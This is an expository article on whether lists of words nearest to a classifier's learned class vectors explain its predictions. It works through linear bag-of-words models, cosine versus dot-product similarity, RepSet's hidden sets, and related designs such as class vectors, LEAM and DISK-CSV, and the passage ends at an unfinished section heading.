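# Explaining a text classifier by the words nearest to its learned class features

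## Text classifiers, word vectors and the step from a nearby word to a reason

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Classifiers can separate spam from other email, sort news by topic, identify the language of a page or label a review as positive or negative. Most learn from examples that people have labelled. Until about 2010, their designers usually chose by hand which properties of a text the program should look at. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia, 2024) describes how neural networks, which work out these properties during training, gradually took over during the next decade.

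Neural classifiers are harder to interpret than the programs they replaced. Some of them, however, contain learned vectors (lists of numbers) that stand for a class or part of one, and they also represent each word as a vector. Anyone with access to such a model can therefore look up which words lie nearest to a class. Researchers have offered these word lists as explanations, for instance for RepSet, a classifier that compares documents with learned sets of vectors. But if "doctor", "symptoms" and "infection" lie nearest to the vector for a medical class, one still has to infer that these words lead the model to call a text medical. That inference can fail at several points, which are easiest to see by looking at a classifier that doesn't need it.

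### Scores and probabilities

A classifier first turns a text into features, which are numbers that describe it. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is a score:

z = w · x + b

Here x is the list of features, w is the list of weights and b is the bias. To compute the dot product w · x, we multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results.

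*Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) works through a short film review with six features. The review contains three words from a list of positive words (weight 2.5), two from a list of negative words (−5.0), one "no" (−1.2), three first- or second-person pronouns (0.5) and no exclamation mark (2.0), and the logarithm of its length is 4.19 (0.7). Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results to a bias of 0.1 gives a score of 0.833 for "positive". A function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 converts this score to a probability of 0.70.

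With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and its own score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Scores of 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become probabilities of about 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, because a number added to every score cancels out.

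A feature can strongly affect a class's score and still do little to separate that class from a particular rival. In another of the textbook's examples, an exclamation mark has a weight of 3.5 for positive reviews, 3.1 for negative ones and −5.3 for neutral ones. It therefore multiplies the odds of positive against negative by only about 1.5, but the odds of positive against neutral by about 6,600.

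### The bag-of-words classifier

The simplest features are the words themselves. A bag-of-words classifier has one feature for each word in its vocabulary and ignores word order. If the score is linear, as above, each pair of word and class has exactly one weight, so we can see which words drive a class by reading its weights.

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, trained such a model on posts from twenty internet discussion groups. Its vocabulary of 70,631 words gave it about 1.4 million weights. Each feature's value was a word's frequency in the post, adjusted for how rare the word is elsewhere. A word's share of a post's class score is its weight times its feature value, plus an equal portion of the bias, and the shares add up exactly to the score. With plain counts, deleting a word would lower the score by exactly its weight times its count. Arras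 and colleagues rescaled each post's feature vector to the same length, so in their model deleting a word also changes the other values slightly.

The model assigned 80.10% of the test posts to the right group. Three neural networks that the team trained for comparison scored between 79.75% and 80.19%. These 2016 scores are close partly because discussion topics differ so much in vocabulary that words alone are nearly enough to separate them. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, point out that bag-of-words features cannot match paraphrases and do relatively poorly on standard tests of text similarity.

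An explanation of a text classifier can cover a whole class or a single prediction. The weights for a class are the same for every text, but each is multiplied by a feature value from the text being classified, so a word with a very large weight contributes nothing to a post in which it does not occur. Arras and colleagues produced both kinds of explanation: a coloured map of the words in a single post, and a list of the thirty words with the highest shares for a class across all test posts. A list of the words nearest to a class vector explains the class, but it does not depend on the text being classified, so by itself it cannot account for any particular prediction.

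The linear model's thirty-word lists include some surprising words: "she" for the medical group, and "pat", "henry" and "nicho" for the space group. They are listed because of where they occur in the posts. One medical post in the test set uses "she" 18 times. In the training posts, 79.1% of the occurrences of "henry" are in the space group, and "nicho" occurs only in nine space posts. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a word that happens to occur in only one class tends to get a very high weight, unless the training procedure penalises large weights. The lists for one of the neural networks look much better to a human reader. Its space list, for example, starts with "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA".

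### Faithful and plausible explanations

That reason alone does not justify preferring the second set of lists. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reaches its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. The linear model's list, which includes "henry", is faithful but not very plausible. A list of sensible space words may also be faithful, but we can't conclude that from how sensible the words are.

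Their worst case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not prevent this mistake, because their judgements measure plausibility. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust but would still know nothing about how the model works.

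Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a neural model can be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify, so they call for grading faithfulness by degree rather than judging it yes or no. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness to the reader as separate dimensions that each need their own evaluation.

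### Words as vectors

A bag-of-words model treats all words as equally different from one another. If "weightlessness" never occurs in the training posts, the model of Arras and colleagues ignores it, even if it was trained on many posts about "orbit". Word vectors remove this limitation by using an observation linguists made in the 1950s, that words in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. A word's surroundings can therefore stand in for its meaning, and the simplest way to record them is to count the words that occur nearby.

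*Embeddings*, another chapter of the same textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), gives word counts from Wikipedia. "Pie" occurs 442 times near "cherry", 60 times near "strawberry" and 5 times near "information". For "data" the counts are 8, 0 and 3,982. If we use only these two context words and put the "data" count first, the vectors are (8, 442) for "cherry", (0, 60) for "strawberry" and (3982, 5) for "information". Neural models use vectors that are denser and shorter than full count vectors, often with a few hundred numbers, learned from large amounts of text. Words used in similar contexts still tend to have similar vectors. In one such set, the words near "sweet" include "honey", "candy", "juice" and "chocolate".

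"Near" needs a definition. One candidate is the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way and also when they are simply long. Another is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the vectors and runs from −1 to 1. It can rank words very differently from the dot product. By dot product, "cherry" is closer to "information" (34,066) than to "strawberry" (26,520), because "information" is such a frequent word that its vector is very long. By cosine, "cherry" has a similarity of almost 1.00 to "strawberry" and about 0.02 to "information".

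Cosine gives the sensible answer here and is the usual choice for comparing word meanings, but it can be the wrong choice for finding out what a model does. Suppose the class vector is (1, 1) and two words are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each word has a dot product of 1 with the class vector and a cosine of 0.71. Now suppose we double the first number in every word vector and halve the second, then halve the first number in the class vector and double the second. The class vector becomes (0.5, 2) and the words become (2, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both dot products are still 1, so a model that uses dot products behaves the same. But the cosines are now 0.24 and 0.97, so the second word appears much closer to the class than the first.

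Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that this freedom exists in a family of linear models common in recommender systems. One standard training objective leaves the scaling arbitrary, which makes the cosines arbitrary too, while another fixes the scaling. They expect similar trouble in deep networks but have not proved it. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result and attributes the problem to a mismatch between the training objective and the similarity measure. If the model keeps all its vectors at length 1 during training, the arbitrary rescaling is no longer possible, and cosine and straight-line distance rank neighbours identically. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 only after training does not fix the problem. Both papers support comparing vectors the same way the model compared them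 during training.

### How the exact answer disappears

A text classifier that represents words as vectors can still be explained exactly. Suppose it adds up the vectors of all the words in a text and scores each class by taking the dot product of the sum with that class's weight vector. The score is then a sum of one term per word, the dot product of that word's vector with the class's weight vector. Ranking the vocabulary by this dot product shows exactly which words raise the score most each time they occur. Jurafsky and Martin suggest reading a class's weight vector as a prototype of the class, where the dot product measures similarity to the prototype. This reading is literally correct for this simple model, and finding the nearest words by dot product is as good as reading a table of weights.

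The difficulty arises when the model computes new features from the word vectors. The neural networks that Arras and colleagues trained compute each feature by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the vectors of one, two or three consecutive words, adding a bias and replacing any negative result with zero. The network repeats this at every position in the post and keeps only the highest value, called the feature's activation. The most accurate network had 800 such features, each computed from two consecutive words. To score a class, the network multiplies each activation by an output weight for that class, sums the results and adds a bias.

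A word no longer has its own weight in such a network, and its effect depends on the rest of the text. Suppose "orbit" brings a one-word feature to 2.0, "rocket" brings it to 1.8, and the feature's output weight for the space class is 3. The feature then adds 6 to the score. Deleting only "rocket" doesn't change the score. Deleting only "orbit" lowers it by 0.6, because "rocket" still brings the feature to 1.8. Deleting both can lower it by the full 6. No single number therefore measures how much "rocket" matters to the class, and the same word may also activate other features whose output weights are negative.

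### Five premises

A nearest-word lookup is meant to recover the lost list. It takes a class feature (a learned vector or set of vectors that the classifier uses to recognise a class) and returns the vocabulary words whose vectors are most similar to it. The result shows which words drive predictions of that class only if five conditions hold. They hold by construction in the linear bag-of-words model, where every feature is a word, but in a neural classifier each one needs evidence for the particular model.

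1. The feature and the words lie in one space, and the lookup compares them as the model does. Two vectors of the same size need not come from the same stage of a network. In deep models, the vector at a word's position has already taken in information from the words around it, and Opitz and colleagues warn that a match between such vectors is not a match between the words of the input.

2. The nearest words are near enough to describe the feature. A lookup always returns something. Even a vector of random numbers has ten nearest words.

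3. The feature acts in the model as its nearest words would. A feature surrounded by words of praise may have a negative output weight for the positive class, or may respond mostly to inputs that are unlike any of its neighbours.

4. The words change the class score in real texts. They have to occur there, and their presence or removal has to make a difference, which "rocket" failed to do in the example above.

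5. Single words suffice to describe what the model uses. Explanations that give each part of a text its own importance usually assume that the parts contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. A model that treats "love" as praise except after "don't" already violates it. Sun gives a case from fact-checking in which the name "Rodney" appears both in a claim and in the evidence for it. The correspondence between the two occurrences supports the verdict, and a list of important words can contain "Rodney" without showing that correspondence.

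## A classifier that compares documents with learned sets of vectors

RepSet is a neural text classifier that pairs the words of a document with vectors it learns during training. Skianis, Nikolentzos and colleagues designed it in *Rep the Set* (2019) for data that come as sets of vectors, such as the words of a document or the nodes of a graph. They called it "highly interpretable" because, in a model trained on sports news, some of the learned vectors lay close to sports words. RepSet is better suited to explanation by nearest words than most neural classifiers because it takes dot products directly between word vectors and learned vectors, so both lie in the same space by design.

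Sets are hard to use with ordinary classifiers, which need a fixed number of features in a fixed order. A document may contain ten different words or several hundred, and in a set they have no order. One earlier solution was nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new document the most common class among the labelled documents closest to it. This requires a distance between documents, such as the well-known word mover's distance, which is the smallest total distance that one document's words must travel in the space of word vectors to turn into the other's. Another solution was a neural network that sums or averages the vectors in a set, which can lose information. RepSet instead compares every document with a few dozen artificial documents, called hidden sets, whose "words" are vectors that it learns.

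### Matching a document with a hidden set

RepSet represents a document as the set of its word vectors v₁, v₂ and so on. Skianis and colleagues took these vectors from word2vec, a public collection, and removed very common words using a standard list. A hidden set is a set of vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, with the same number of dimensions as the word vectors.

To measure how well a document agrees with a hidden set, the model pairs words with hidden vectors. The value of a pair is

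f(v, u) = ReLU(v · u)

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each word can belong to at most one pair, and so can each hidden vector. Among all the pairings that respect these limits, the model finds the one with the highest total value. Mathematicians call this problem maximum bipartite matching, "bipartite" because every pair joins a member of one group to a member of another. In symbols, the model chooses numbers zᵢⱼ, equal to 1 if word i and hidden vector j form a pair and 0 otherwise, that

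maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ ReLU(vᵢ · uⱼ)

subject to Σᵢ zᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every hidden vector j, and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every word i.

Suppose a document has three words with two-number vectors and the hidden set has two vectors. The values of the possible pairs are:

| Word | u₁ = (1, 0) | u₂ = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| striker (3, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| goal (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| wicket (−1, 2) | 0 | 1 |

"Striker" has the highest value with both hidden vectors, but it can pair with only one of them. Pairing it with u₁ leaves "goal" for u₂ and gives a total of 3 + 2 = 5. Pairing it with u₂ leaves "goal" for u₁ and gives 4 + 2 = 6. This is the highest possible total, so it is the matching value of this document with this hidden set. "Wicket" remains unpaired and adds nothing. Word order doesn't affect the matching value, so the model gives the same output for every ordering of a document's words.

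Most words in a real document remain unpaired in any one matching. The sports articles that Skianis and colleagues used contain 117 different words on average, and each hidden set in their word experiment had 20 vectors. At least 97 words of an average article therefore contribute nothing to a given matching value, though they may pair with vectors in other hidden sets.

### How a hidden set affects a class

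A model with m hidden sets solves m matching problems for each document and collects the matching values in a list x = (x₁, …, xₘ). These are the features of an ordinary linear classifier:

class probabilities = softmax(Wx + b)

W is a table of output weights with one row per class and one column per hidden set, and b holds one bias per class. Hidden set k adds W(c, k) · xₖ to the score of class c. The matching values xₖ are never negative, so the sign of the output weight determines whether the set raises or lowers the score.

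Only these output weights link a hidden set to a class. RepSet gives every set a weight for every class and doesn't reserve any set for a particular one. If a hidden set has a matching value of 10 for a cricket article, and output weights of 0.3 for cricket and −0.2 for football, it adds 3 to the article's cricket score and subtracts 2 from its football score. If the two weights were swapped, the same set, with the same nearest words, would favour football just as strongly.

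The output weights are also useful only if the matching value varies between classes. If a hidden set had a value of 10 for every article, it would change each class score by a fixed amount. It would act as an extra bias and could not help distinguish articles, however large its output weights were.

All the vectors in a hidden set share the same output weights, because the model adds up the values of the set's pairs before it multiplies by W. If one vector in the set pairs with "batsman" and another with "goal", both pairs move the score of a given class in the same direction.

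### ApproxRepSet

Exact matching is slow. The algorithm that Skianis and colleagues used takes time proportional to mn + n² log n, where n is now the total number of vectors in the document and the hidden set, and m is the number of possible pairs. An average sports article and a hidden set of 20 vectors give 137 vectors and 2,340 possible pairs, and a model with 50 hidden sets solves 50 matching problems of this kind per article.

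Skianis and colleagues therefore also proposed ApproxRepSet, which drops one of the two limits on pairing. If the document has at least as many words as the hidden set has vectors, each hidden vector can still pair with only one word, but a word can now pair with any number of hidden vectors. Each hidden vector then simply pairs with the word that gives the highest value:

xₖ = Σⱼ maxᵢ ReLU(vᵢ · uⱼ)

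In the example, both hidden vectors now pair with "striker", and the matching value rises from 6 to 3 + 4 = 7. The value can never be lower than in the exact version, because ApproxRepSet still allows every pairing that the exact version allows. If the document is shorter than the hidden set, as many tweets are, ApproxRepSet instead pairs each word only with its best hidden vector, and several words can share one.

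*Set-to-Sequence Methods in Machine Learning* (2021), a review of neural networks for sets, describes the dropped constraint as a limit on the values of the hidden vectors. The constraint actually applies to the pairing, and the hidden vectors can take any values in both versions.

With the simplified formula, the model closely resembles the networks that Arras and colleagues trained, which computed features from word vectors and kept only the highest value of each feature in the document. A hidden vector in ApproxRepSet works like one of those features, but it applies only to single words and has no bias. In the exact version, the value of a word also depends on which other words could be matched to the same hidden vectors.

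### Why hidden vectors might come to resemble words

Hidden vectors start as random numbers, so their nearest words mean nothing at first. Training then changes the vectors in small steps, each of which reduces the model's error on labelled documents. For one document the error is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The effect of a hidden vector uⱼ on the error passes through three stages:

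1. The error changes with the score of class c at the rate p(c) − y(c), where p(c) is the predicted probability of the class and y(c) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.
2. The score of class c changes with the matching value xₖ at the rate W(c, k).
3. The matching value changes with uⱼ in the direction of the word vector v that is its partner, because the pair contributes v · uⱼ to the total.

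Multiplying the three rates and reversing the sign, since training should reduce the error, gives the update

new uⱼ = old uⱼ + η · sₖ · v

with sₖ = Σ (y(c) − p(c)) · W(c, k), summed over the classes.

The learning rate η is a small positive number. Each step therefore adds or subtracts a multiple of the word vector just paired with the hidden vector. The hidden vector does not change if it is unpaired or if its pair has a value of zero.

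Since y(c) is 1 only for the correct class, sₖ equals the set's output weight for the correct class minus the average of its output weights, weighted by the predicted class probabilities. Suppose the hidden set in the example has output weights of 0.5 for football, −0.3 for cricket and 0.1 for tennis, and the model gives the document probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average is 0.18. If football is correct, sₖ is 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. With a learning rate of 0.1, training adds 0.032 times the vector of "striker" to u₂ and 0.032 times the vector of "goal" to u₁. If cricket were correct instead, sₖ would be −0.3 − 0.18 = −0.48, and training would subtract 0.048 times the same word vectors.

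Under plain gradient descent, the training procedure that applies exactly these updates, a hidden vector at the end of training equals

starting vector + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

The sum covers every word that the vector paired with, and each word's coefficient is the net total of its additions and subtractions. Many training procedures also rescale the individual numbers in each update, in which case the equation holds only approximately. The process can also reinforce itself, because adding the vector of "striker" to u₂ raises their dot product, which makes the two more likely to pair in the next football article.

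This is a reason to expect hidden vectors to resemble words, and even words of the right class. A hidden set with a high output weight for cricket gains the words it pairs with in cricket articles and loses the words it pairs with in articles from classes where its weight is low. But this is only a tendency and is not guaranteed, for several reasons.

Training adds updates to the random starting vector, which can outweigh it but don't remove it. If the sum of the updates is as long as the starting vector and at right angles to it, the final vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the sum. If the sum is three times as long, the similarity is 0.95. The updates shrink as the predictions improve, so how far the hidden vectors move depends on the task. If a model quickly learns to classify its training articles correctly, little error remains to move them further.

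The vector also contains the subtracted words, but a nearest-word lookup cannot show them. Suppose the updates to a hidden vector amount to "striker" minus "wicket", and that the starting vector is negligible. With the vectors from the example, the result is (3, 1) − (−1, 2) = (4, −1). Its cosine similarity is 0.84 with "striker" and 0.97 with "goal", so the nearest word is "goal", which was not used to make the vector. "Wicket" was one of the two words used, yet it ranks last, with a similarity of −0.65.

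Output weights also change during training. A hidden set's vectors may move close to football words while its football weight is high, and remain somewhat close to them after that weight has fallen. We therefore need both the vectors and the final output weights to tell what a trained hidden set does.

### Accuracy on the sports articles

The published word lists come from a model trained on BBCSPORT, a collection of 737 BBC articles from 2004 and 2005. According to *BBCSport*, a page in the IEEE DataPort data archive, its five classes are athletics, cricket, football, rugby and tennis. Skianis and colleagues trained on about 70% of the articles and tested on the rest, using five different splits. The average test error was 2.00% for RepSet, with a standard deviation of 0.89 percentage points, and 4.27% for ApproxRepSet.

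The best competing method in the comparison, a version of the word mover's distance that learns from the class labels, had an error of 2.10%. Each test set contains 220 articles, so the two methods each misclassified between four and five articles per split on average, and differed by about a fifth of an article.

A simpler method does equally well. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2021), in *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance*, classified the same articles by word counts, adjusted for how rare each word is, using a nearest-neighbour method that gives closer neighbours more influence. The error was 2.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.7. On the other seven text collections that Skianis and colleagues used, the word counts had a lower error than RepSet on three and a higher one on four. Sato and colleagues also found that 30 of the 737 sports articles have an exact duplicate, and that some duplicates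 in the collections they examined appear in both the training and test sets.

A classifier can also reach low error without training its hidden sets. Wu, Yen and colleagues (2018), in *Word Mover's Embedding*, compared each document with short sets of random vectors and passed the results to a linear classifier. They drew every number in these vectors at random from the range that the real word vectors cover and never trained them. Only the weights of the linear classifier were learned from the class labels. The method's error on the sports articles was 1.8%. Wu and colleagues still suggested thinking of the number of vectors in a random set as the number of "global topics" in the documents, which shows that people can see topics even in untrained sets.

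The random-set method is only an approximate control for RepSet, because it measures similarity by the word mover's distance and uses up to 4,096 random sets, while the RepSet model behind the word lists had 50 trained sets. A closer test would leave RepSet's hidden sets at their random starting values and train only W and b. Still, an error of about 2% on these articles is weak evidence that a model's hidden sets contain meaningful words, because one method reached it without hidden sets and another reached it with random ones.

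### The published word lists

For their demonstration, Skianis and colleagues trained a model with 50 hidden sets of 20 vectors each. They chose five of the sets and looked up the words most similar to the vectors in each, using cosine similarity. They also looked up the word nearest to each set's centroid, which is the average of its vectors.

| Hidden set | Words nearest to its vectors, in alphabetical order | Word nearest to its centroid |
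|---|---|---|
| 1 | champions, chelsea, club, football, striker | footballing |
| 2 | arsenal, france, madrid, qualify, striker, united | ARSENAL_Wenger |
| 3 | athlete, olympic, olympics, pentathlon, sport | Olympic_Medalist |
| 4 | coach, cup, goal, penalty, rugby | rugby |
| 5 | batsman, batting, match, playing, striker | batsman |

Skianis and colleagues concluded that the vectors in a hidden set can be seen as the terms of a "hidden document" that is likely to relate to the topics of the classes. They noted that some of the words nearest to these vectors are cricket positions and others are names of famous football teams.

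The lists are good evidence that training moved some hidden vectors towards the words of the articles. The lookup searched the vocabulary of word vectors pre-trained on general news, and random vectors would be unlikely to produce so many sports terms. That vocabulary includes joined phrases such as "ARSENAL_Wenger". A classifier that receives an article as single words never gets such a phrase as input, so the phrase can only label a region of the vector space and cannot be one of the words that drive the classification.

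It is much less certain whether the lists explain the classification, because every class in the data is a sport. A hidden vector near "sport" may have about the same value for articles in all five classes, in which case it doesn't help to tell them apart. The useful words are more typical of one sport than of another. "Batsman" and "batting" suggest cricket, "pentathlon" suggests athletics, and "chelsea" and "arsenal" suggest football. Hidden set 4 is harder to match to a sport, since "penalty", "cup", "coach" and "goal" suit football at least as well as rugby. None of the words clearly belongs to tennis.

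Skianis and colleagues do not report any of the output weights that connect the five hidden sets to the classes, so even in the clear cases readers cannot check how a set affects each class's score. There are only 25 of these weights, one for each combination of set and class. The gradient argument makes it reasonable to guess that hidden set 5, with "batsman" and "batting", has a high output weight for cricket. But the set could also matter mainly by lowering the score for rugby, or another set with similar vectors and opposite weights could cancel its effect.

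The word "striker" is the clearest example of the problem, as it appears in hidden sets 1, 2 and 5. Sets 1 and 2 seem to be about football and set 5 about cricket, where the striker is the batsman facing the bowling. The model gives each word only one vector, so both uses share it. Since all vectors in a hidden set share its output weights, "striker" and "batsman" push the class scores in the same direction whenever they pair with vectors in set 5. If those weights favour cricket, "striker" raises the cricket score through set 5, while it may raise the football score through sets 1 and 2. Its total effect depends on the output weights and matching values of all three sets, and of any of the other 45 with which it pairs. The word lists don't show this total, but scoring a document that contains only "striker" would.

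Hidden sets can also be redundant. In a separate test, Skianis and colleagues trained a model with two hidden sets to tell apart four documents of two vectors each. It succeeded completely, but the two hidden sets learned very similar patterns, and a model with only one did just as well. The number of hidden sets with sensible word lists therefore need not match the number of distinct things a model has learned.

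The same test raises a doubt about the last column of the table. All four tiny documents had the same centroid, so a method that uses only averages could not have separated them. RepSet could separate them because it compares individual vectors, not centroids. Two hidden sets with the same centroid can also give different values for the same document. The sets {(2, 0), (0, 2)} and {(1, 1), (1, 1)} both have the centroid (1, 1), so a lookup would return the same word for both. But when matched with a document whose word vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first set has a value of 4 and the second a value of 2.

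The table also covers very little of the model. It lists 26 words for five hidden sets, which contain 100 of the model's 1,000 vectors. Skianis and colleagues do not explain how they chose these five sets. Even if only ten of the 50 sets had produced sensible lists, five good ones would have been easy to find. They also do not report the similarities, so a listed word may be very close to its hidden vector or only closer than the other words. Finally, the lookup ranks words by cosine similarity, but the model uses dot products, which can rank them differently.

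Finally, the demonstration has no control. The hidden vectors start with random values, and training adds or subtracts the vectors of words from sports articles, after words like "the" and "of" have been removed. If someone shuffled the class labels before training, the model would have no real connection between words and classes to learn, but some of the words nearest to its hidden vectors might well still be sports words. Running the same lookup on a model trained with shuffled labels would show how much of the table could result from the articles' subject alone.

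## Other learned vectors that stand for a class

RepSet's hidden sets don't belong to particular classes, so their word lists can't explain a class without the output weights. Several other designs make the link to the class explicit by giving each class its own vector, set of vectors or set of features. But a list of nearest words is a correct explanation only if the model scores a text by its nearness to those words, and most of these designs score texts differently or combine this nearness with other computations.

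### One vector per class among the word vectors

Sachan and Kumar (2015), in *Class Vectors*, learned one vector per class at the same time as the word vectors. They started from skip-gram, a training method that adjusts each word's vector so that it predicts the words around it. They then treated each class as an extra word that stands next to every word of every text in the class. Training maximises

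Σ log p(neighbour | word) + λ Σ log p(word | class)

with λ set to 1. Each of these probabilities rises with the dot product of the two vectors involved, so a class vector moves towards the vectors of words that occur in its texts. The classes have to be trained together. When Sachan and Kumar learned a class vector only from the texts of its own class, it lost its power to separate the classes.

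Sachan and Kumar tested the method on Amazon reviews of electronics and Yelp reviews of restaurants, each labelled positive or negative. The entries most similar to the positive Amazon vector include "awesome", "great_buy" and "works_like_a_charm", and those most similar to the negative one include "worthless", "piece_of_crap" and "wasted_my_money". Before training, they had joined frequent phrases into single vocabulary entries, so "not_very_good" and "fine_but" can appear on the negative Yelp list. With a vocabulary of single words, the list could have included only the separate words in these phrases, such as "not" and "good".

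The simplest way to classify a review with these vectors is to add up, for each class, the logarithm of a softmax score for every word in the review. In this score each word has a fixed share, as in a bag-of-words model:

share of word w in class c = v(c) · v(w) − a constant for the class

With two classes, only the difference between a word's two shares affects the decision. A word equally similar to both class vectors could therefore appear high on both lists and have almost no effect. This rule was 84.06% accurate on Amazon and 87.85% on Yelp, while Naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts, reached 86.25% and 89.77%.

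One possible reason is that training and scoring use different word vectors. Skip-gram keeps two vectors for every word, one for predicting its neighbours and one for being predicted. The class vectors were trained to predict words, so training compared them with the second kind, but the scoring rule compares them with the first.

Sachan and Kumar got much better results by using the difference between a word's two log scores as its feature value in a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. Accuracy rose to 91.70% on Amazon and 94.83% on Yelp, compared with 92.00% and 93.98% for the best plain word-count features. But the logistic regression learns its own weight for each word and multiplies the difference by it, so a negative weight would make a word count against the class whose vector it resembles. If a word's feature is this fixed difference whenever the word occurs, a logistic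 regression without a penalty on large weights would make the same predictions for any nonzero differences, because its weights could undo any rescaling. To explain the more accurate classifier, we should therefore read its final weights and not the class vectors.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Embedding of Words and Labels for Text Classification*, also placed classes and words in one space, but used the class vectors, which they called label embeddings, for a different purpose. Their model, LEAM, computes the cosine similarity between every word in a text and every label vector. It combines the similarities of neighbouring words and keeps only the highest result over all labels at each position. A softmax over the whole text turns these values into attention weights β. The model then averages the word vectors using these weights and passes the average to a separate output layer:

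z = Σ βₗ vₗ

class scores = W₂z + b₂

A word near the label vector for sports gets a large attention weight, but the output layer determines which class the word supports. The word's contribution to class c is its attention weight times the dot product of its vector with row c of W₂, and this could be larger for a class other than sports. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by adding a training term that penalises the output layer if it fails to assign each label vector to its own class. Words very close to a label vector are therefore likely to support that class, but this is not guaranteed.

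LEAM assigned 77.42% of the Yahoo questions in a test set to the correct one of ten topics, compared with 68.90% for a bag-of-words model. Wang and colleagues showed that each label vector is more similar to the average text of its own class than to those of other classes, and they highlighted the words with the highest attention weights in two example questions. They published no lists of the words nearest to the label vectors, and such lists would be hard to interpret. When a class has a descriptive name, such as "Computers & Internet", training starts its label vector from the pre-trained vectors of the words in the name, so a lookup might well return "computers" and "internet" before the model has seen any labelled text.

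### Words that explain a substitute

Class vectors can also help to replace a complicated network with a simple classifier. Babiker, Kim and Goebel (2021), in *DISK-CSV*, trained a neural network together with one "class semantic vector" for each class. Their loss, the quantity that training reduces, has four terms:

L = L(classifier) + λ₁(1 − cos(x̄, tanh v)) + λ₂(1 − cos(h, tanh v)) − λ₃D

- L(classifier) is the network's ordinary classification error.
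- The λ₁ term brings the average of the text's word vectors, x̄, closer in direction to v, the vector of the class that the network predicts. The function tanh squeezes every number in v into the range from −1 to 1.
- The λ₂ term does the same for h, the network's last internal vector, from which it computes the class scores.
- D adds up the squared distances between the class vectors. Subtracting it rewards vectors that are far apart.

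After training, Babiker and colleagues kept only the word vectors and the class vectors. The resulting classifier, called the student, averages the word vectors of a text and chooses the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to that average. To explain a prediction, they ranked the text's words by cosine similarity to the chosen class vector.

Like the classifier that adds up word vectors, the student has an exact explanation. The length of the average x̄ is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which class scores highest. Without it, each word contributes its dot product with v/‖v‖, divided by the number of words. The published explanation ranks words by cosine instead. A word with a cosine of 0.9 with the class vector and a length of 1 therefore ranks above a word with a cosine of 0.6 and a length of 3, although the second contributes twice as much to the score.

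Babiker and colleagues trained six kinds of network on each of four collections: film reviews from IMDB, news from AG News, encyclopedia entries from DBpedia and nurses' notes from calls to HealthLink, a Canadian telephone health service. In all 24 combinations, the student was more accurate than the network it came from. The table gives the test accuracies, in per cent, for a transformer and an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word.

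| Collection | Transformer | Its student | LSTM | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 77.86 | 81.87 | 74.66 | 79.12 |
| AG News | 88.35 | 90.41 | 87.50 | 90.09 |
| DBpedia | 94.30 | 94.38 | 85.93 | 92.80 |
| HealthLink | 68.94 | 72.16 | 67.12 | 71.71 |

The networks were not strong competitors, because they started from random word vectors, received no tuning, and read at most 50 words of a film review and 20 of a news item. The student's higher accuracy still makes it a useful classifier, but also a doubtful explanation of the network. On the film reviews, the transformer and its student differ in accuracy by about four percentage points, so they must disagree on at least 1,000 of the 25,000 test reviews. On those reviews, the words that explain the student's answer cannot explain the transformer's. Even when the two agree, their reasons may differ, because the student ignores word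 order and the transformer doesn't. Babiker and colleagues' word-deletion tests also measured the student's behaviour.

Without the λ₁ term, the student's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) on DBpedia fell from 0.88 to 0.04. The remaining terms tie the class vectors to the network's internal vectors, but this was not enough to make the class vectors useful for comparison with averaged word vectors. The student works because training fits the class vectors and the word vectors to each other.

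Babiker and colleagues also score phrases, by averaging the vectors of their words and comparing the average with a class vector. In their examples, the scores for the positive class are 0.756 for "good", −0.151 for "not good", −0.607 for "sucks" and 0.688 for "not sucks". No single model can produce all four scores this way, because the sign of a phrase's score is the sign of the sum of its words' dot products with the class vector. "Not" would need a negative dot product with the positive class vector to make "not good" negative, and a positive one to make "not sucks" positive. The medical examples contain a similar conflict, since "cold" and "fever" each count towards care at home but together count against it. The scores may come from several trained models or from a different calculation, but they are not evidence that averaging can handle negation.

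### A set of vectors for each class

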